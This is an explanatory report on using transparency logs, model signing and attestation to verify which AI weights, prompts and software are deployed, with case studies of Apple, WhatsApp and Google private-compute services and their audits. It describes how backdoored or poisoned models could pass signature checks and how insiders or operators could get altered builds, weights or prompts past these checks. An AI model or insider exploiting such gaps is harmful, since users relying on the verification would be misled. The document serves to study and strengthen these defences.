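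A log of AI models is harder for customers to use. If a bank sees that Larch has logged a new hash for its weights, it can't tell a routine update from a backdoored model. Larch's release team could spot a release it hadn't approved, so the log would help Larch catch one of its own engineers. An outsider would need to see the file behind the hash and know what to look for to detect tampering by Larch itself.

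### When a log fails

Logs can also fail by accident. In 2021 a single bit changed in a hash stored by one of DigiCert's logs, so the log's published root no longer matched its entries. An outside monitor noticed the mismatch, and DigiCert had to replace the log. The effect on the proofs was the same as if someone had altered an entry.

Browsers normally check that a log operator has signed a promise to log a certificate, but not that the certificate later appeared in the log. A dishonest operator could therefore sign the promise and leave the certificate out. Requiring promises from two operators makes this harder.

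Site owners also have to arrange for someone to read the logs. Google can run its own monitor, and smaller organisations can use a monitoring service. A shop owner who has never heard of the logs depends on someone else noticing a false certificate for her site, and that person may not know that she didn't request it.

### Signing models that people download

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), from Google, the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool would work with models of any size and format.

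A publisher uses the tool to hash the model's files, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. One signature can therefore cover weights spread across hundreds of files. After downloading the model, a user hashes her copies of the files, rebuilds the manifest and checks it against the signature.

She also has to know whose signature to expect. If the publisher signed with an ordinary secret key, she needs the matching public key from a source she trusts. The other main option is Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as work email, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Rekor, a public transparency log, records these signatures, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

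Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the command for checking a model's signature. The user has to enter the signer's expected identity and the service that verifies that identity. Otherwise, a poisoned model that an attacker signed with his own account would pass the check, because the signature would be valid.

Rekor could help a publisher as certificate logs helped Google. Suppose Larch released a small open model and signed it with its release team's account. If someone stole access to the account and signed another model, Larch could find the unauthorised signature in Rekor, provided someone at Larch was watching for it.

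NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog, but customers have to install two tools and run a separate check to verify the signature, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA's own software for running the models does compare downloaded files with checksums automatically, which catches damaged files.

The signing rate in this catalogue is therefore 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers verify the signatures or what share of models elsewhere are signed. Many people probably skip verification because it takes a manual step, whereas Chrome checks certificates automatically. A company could get the same protection for models by setting its software to refuse any model without a valid signature from an approved publisher.

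A signature carries little information about how the publisher made the model. OpenSSF calls the current format a first step and plans to add details such as the hardware and the sources of the training data, but these would still be the publisher's own claims. Signing also does nothing for customers who use a model on the company's servers and never download it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

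In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its main purpose is to keep users' data private, but the design also makes the servers' software harder to change secretly.

Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build and record them in an append-only log. Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The device does the checking, as Chrome does for certificates. If an engineer installed an unlisted version on a server, users' devices would not send data to it.

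Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out privileged access while the servers are running. Apple's staff are not supposed to be able to bypass the privacy protections, even to fix a serious outage, and they can't load additional software to do so. Most companies keep some kind of emergency override, but Apple's administrators would have to put the change into a new build and list it in the transparency log, where outsiders could examine it.

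Apple's tools let outsiders check that the log is consistent, download the programs in each release and run them on a Mac, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also pays rewards for reports of security flaws. But MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple released source code only for select components. Researchers therefore can't rebuild the whole system from source and compare hashes, and they have to study much of it as compiled programs, which are harder to read.

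Apple's promise refers to software, so it is unclear whether the log also covers the model's weights and any system prompt. The research tools let people run demonstration models, so testing with these tools may not show how the production model behaves.

Apple could still publish a build with a well-hidden flaw, and devices would accept the build once it was in the log. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check, and could weaken the check in an update.

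### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could have an AI model summarise their messages without letting Meta read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the goal that any attempt to change the privacy guarantee must either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

A user's phone connects to a machine called the orchestrator, which passes the messages to two other machines. One runs a model that writes the summary, and the other runs a model that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. All three use trusted execution environments. Before it sends any messages, the app checks the orchestrator's attestation and confirms that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the hash of the orchestrator's software. If either check fails, the app closes the connection. The orchestrator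 then checks the other two machines in the same way.

Meta commissioned two outside reviews. The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one, described in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). According to the report, the published hashes cover the software images, their configuration, the model weights and the system prompts. If an engineer swapped the weights, the machine would fail the check at startup. Changing the live prompt would require a new hash signed by Cloudflare.

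This covers more than the software around the model, but outsiders can't examine all of it. Under the plan that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the software images, but only outside firms that sign a confidentiality agreement can see the weights and prompts. Everyone else can see that the prompt has changed, but not whether Meta corrected a typo or added a harmful instruction.

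Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that Meta's documents used transparency-log terms too loosely. Meta referred to "inclusion proofs", which normally show that an entry is in a hash tree, but the system did not appear to use a hash tree. Cloudflare signed each hash and published it on a server, so users had to rely on Cloudflare not to remove an entry later or sign one without publishing it. Witnesses or the growth proofs that certificate logs already provide could reduce that reliance.

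### What one engineer could have changed

The security firm Trail of Bits did the other review. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and the machines, and assumed that the attackers might be Meta staff who could physically reach the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. By the end of the review, Meta had fully resolved six of those eight and partly resolved the other two.

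One of the two partly resolved issues was that nobody outside Meta could rebuild the software images from public source code. Inside Meta, some of the programs in an image did not come from an automatic, recorded build. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have inserted malicious code that was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security engineers. Phones would have accepted the altered image because the log would have recorded it as the official version.

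They proposed separation of duties as the remedy. Before Meta publishes a hash, one engineer should take responsibility for the change, and a second, from an independent security team, should confirm that the hash came from the recorded build of that change. Meta responded that it had introduced automatic builds that check where each program came from, and that it was working towards images that outsiders could reproduce more easily.

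Several other findings concerned the log.

| What Meta intended | What the auditors found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phones accept only software in the monitored log | Phones did not check which log an approval came from, so they could have accepted one from an unmonitored test log | Resolved |
| Phones stop accepting old, flawed versions | Approvals never expired | Resolved |
| A hash identifies one exact set of weights or prompts | The hash did not cover file names, so different arrangements of the same contents could share it | Resolved in the report's summary, unresolved in its detailed entry |

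These flaws arose because the programs checked too little or the hash left something out, not because the hash function itself was flawed. Meta also fixed another flaw, which let a machine's operator interfere with the protected software as it started without changing the measurement that phones check.

Hess and colleagues judged Meta's system by a standard of "eventual transparency", which tolerates malicious code if someone is likely to discover it eventually. This standard may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't protect people who use the service before the code is discovered. Hess and colleagues wanted Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it for inspection. Without a deadline, Meta could log a malicious image, use it for a month and release it for inspection only after replacing it.

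### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones use Gemini models on Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's 100-person-day review of the system. Before its application programs handle any requests, Google publishes their hashes in a ledger. The review mentions no published hashes of the model's weights or system prompt.

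In Google's design, the phone does less checking than in Apple's or Meta's. It encrypts its request with a public key that came with Google's software. Google's key store will decrypt the request only for a server that has a permission token. A central system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. An administrator who altered one server could not get a token for it, but if Google had Borg Prime issue a false token, the phone could not detect it.

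Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design gives users strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. Their conclusion is about privacy, but a company that can approve software altered to copy users' data could also approve software that alters the answers.

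Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check the ledger against the running system, so only Google and the people it gave access to could find out whether someone had compromised a component. Anderson and colleagues were also unsure whether the ledger covered every configuration file that affected security.

Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were genuine, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted signatures made with an attacker's key. The worked example also omitted the check that an entry is in the public log. Google described the instructions as still in development, and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers.

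### Changes that would still pass

The three services differ most in what they record and in who enforces the record.

| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record covers weights and system prompt | Unclear, since Apple's promise refers to software | Yes, but only approved firms can see the contents | The outside review mentions only programs |
| Who rejects unlisted software | The user's device | The WhatsApp app, then the orchestrator | Google's central system |
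| Outsiders can rebuild the software from source | No, Apple has released only part of the source | No | No |
| A change by the operator that would pass | A harmful build that Apple adds to the log | A harmful build, model or prompt that Cloudflare signs | Altered software that the central system approves |

Cloudflare signs the hashes that Meta submits, without approving the contents. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the risk to its reputation is the main deterrent against helping Meta cheat.

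Each company also writes the program its users rely on to connect. Certificate logs benefit because the browser maker and the certificate authority are usually different companies with different interests. Larch's customers would get the same separation by using checking software that Larch did not write.

### Who looks

Most of the public evidence about these three services comes from the companies or from reviewers they hired. The companies let the reviewers publish the flaws they found, but each review covered a system only at one point in time. Hess and colleagues therefore called for public, automated tools to collect, verify and archive everything Meta logs. There are no good figures on how often independent researchers examine new releases.

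Outsiders can also find flaws that a formal audit misses. In 2015 Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, discovered a cryptographic flaw in the procedure that Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority, was about to use. The flaw would have let attackers obtain certificates for websites they did not control. Let's Encrypt fixed it before opening to the public, but a formal security audit had missed it. Ayer could find the flaw because the design was public. Without Meta's permission, outsiders could not check WhatsApp's system prompt for a harmful sentence in this way.

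### Published hashes of deployed weights

As of December 2026, WhatsApp's Private Processing is the closest known example of a frontier developer publishing commitments to the weights it serves. It covers one service. When NCC Group reviewed it, it used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, to write summaries and a model private to Meta to check them.

The service may now cover a frontier model. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Meta's Muse Spark has run on Private Processing since May 2026. If Meta still logs weights as it planned in 2025, it should be publishing a hash of that model too, though no outside review has confirmed that it does. No developer is known to make such commitments for its main chatbot.

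Publishing a hash of a large weights file would take a developer almost no effort. When hashing a system prompt, the developer should also include a secret random number so that others can't use the hash to confirm guesses at the prompt, but the formula in Trail of Bits' report doesn't include one.

A hash is useful in a later dispute only if the file it was computed from still exists. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that Meta deposit its private weights and prompts with a third party. An investigator could then check the deposited files against the hashes to establish what the servers had been running, even if Meta had deleted its own copies.
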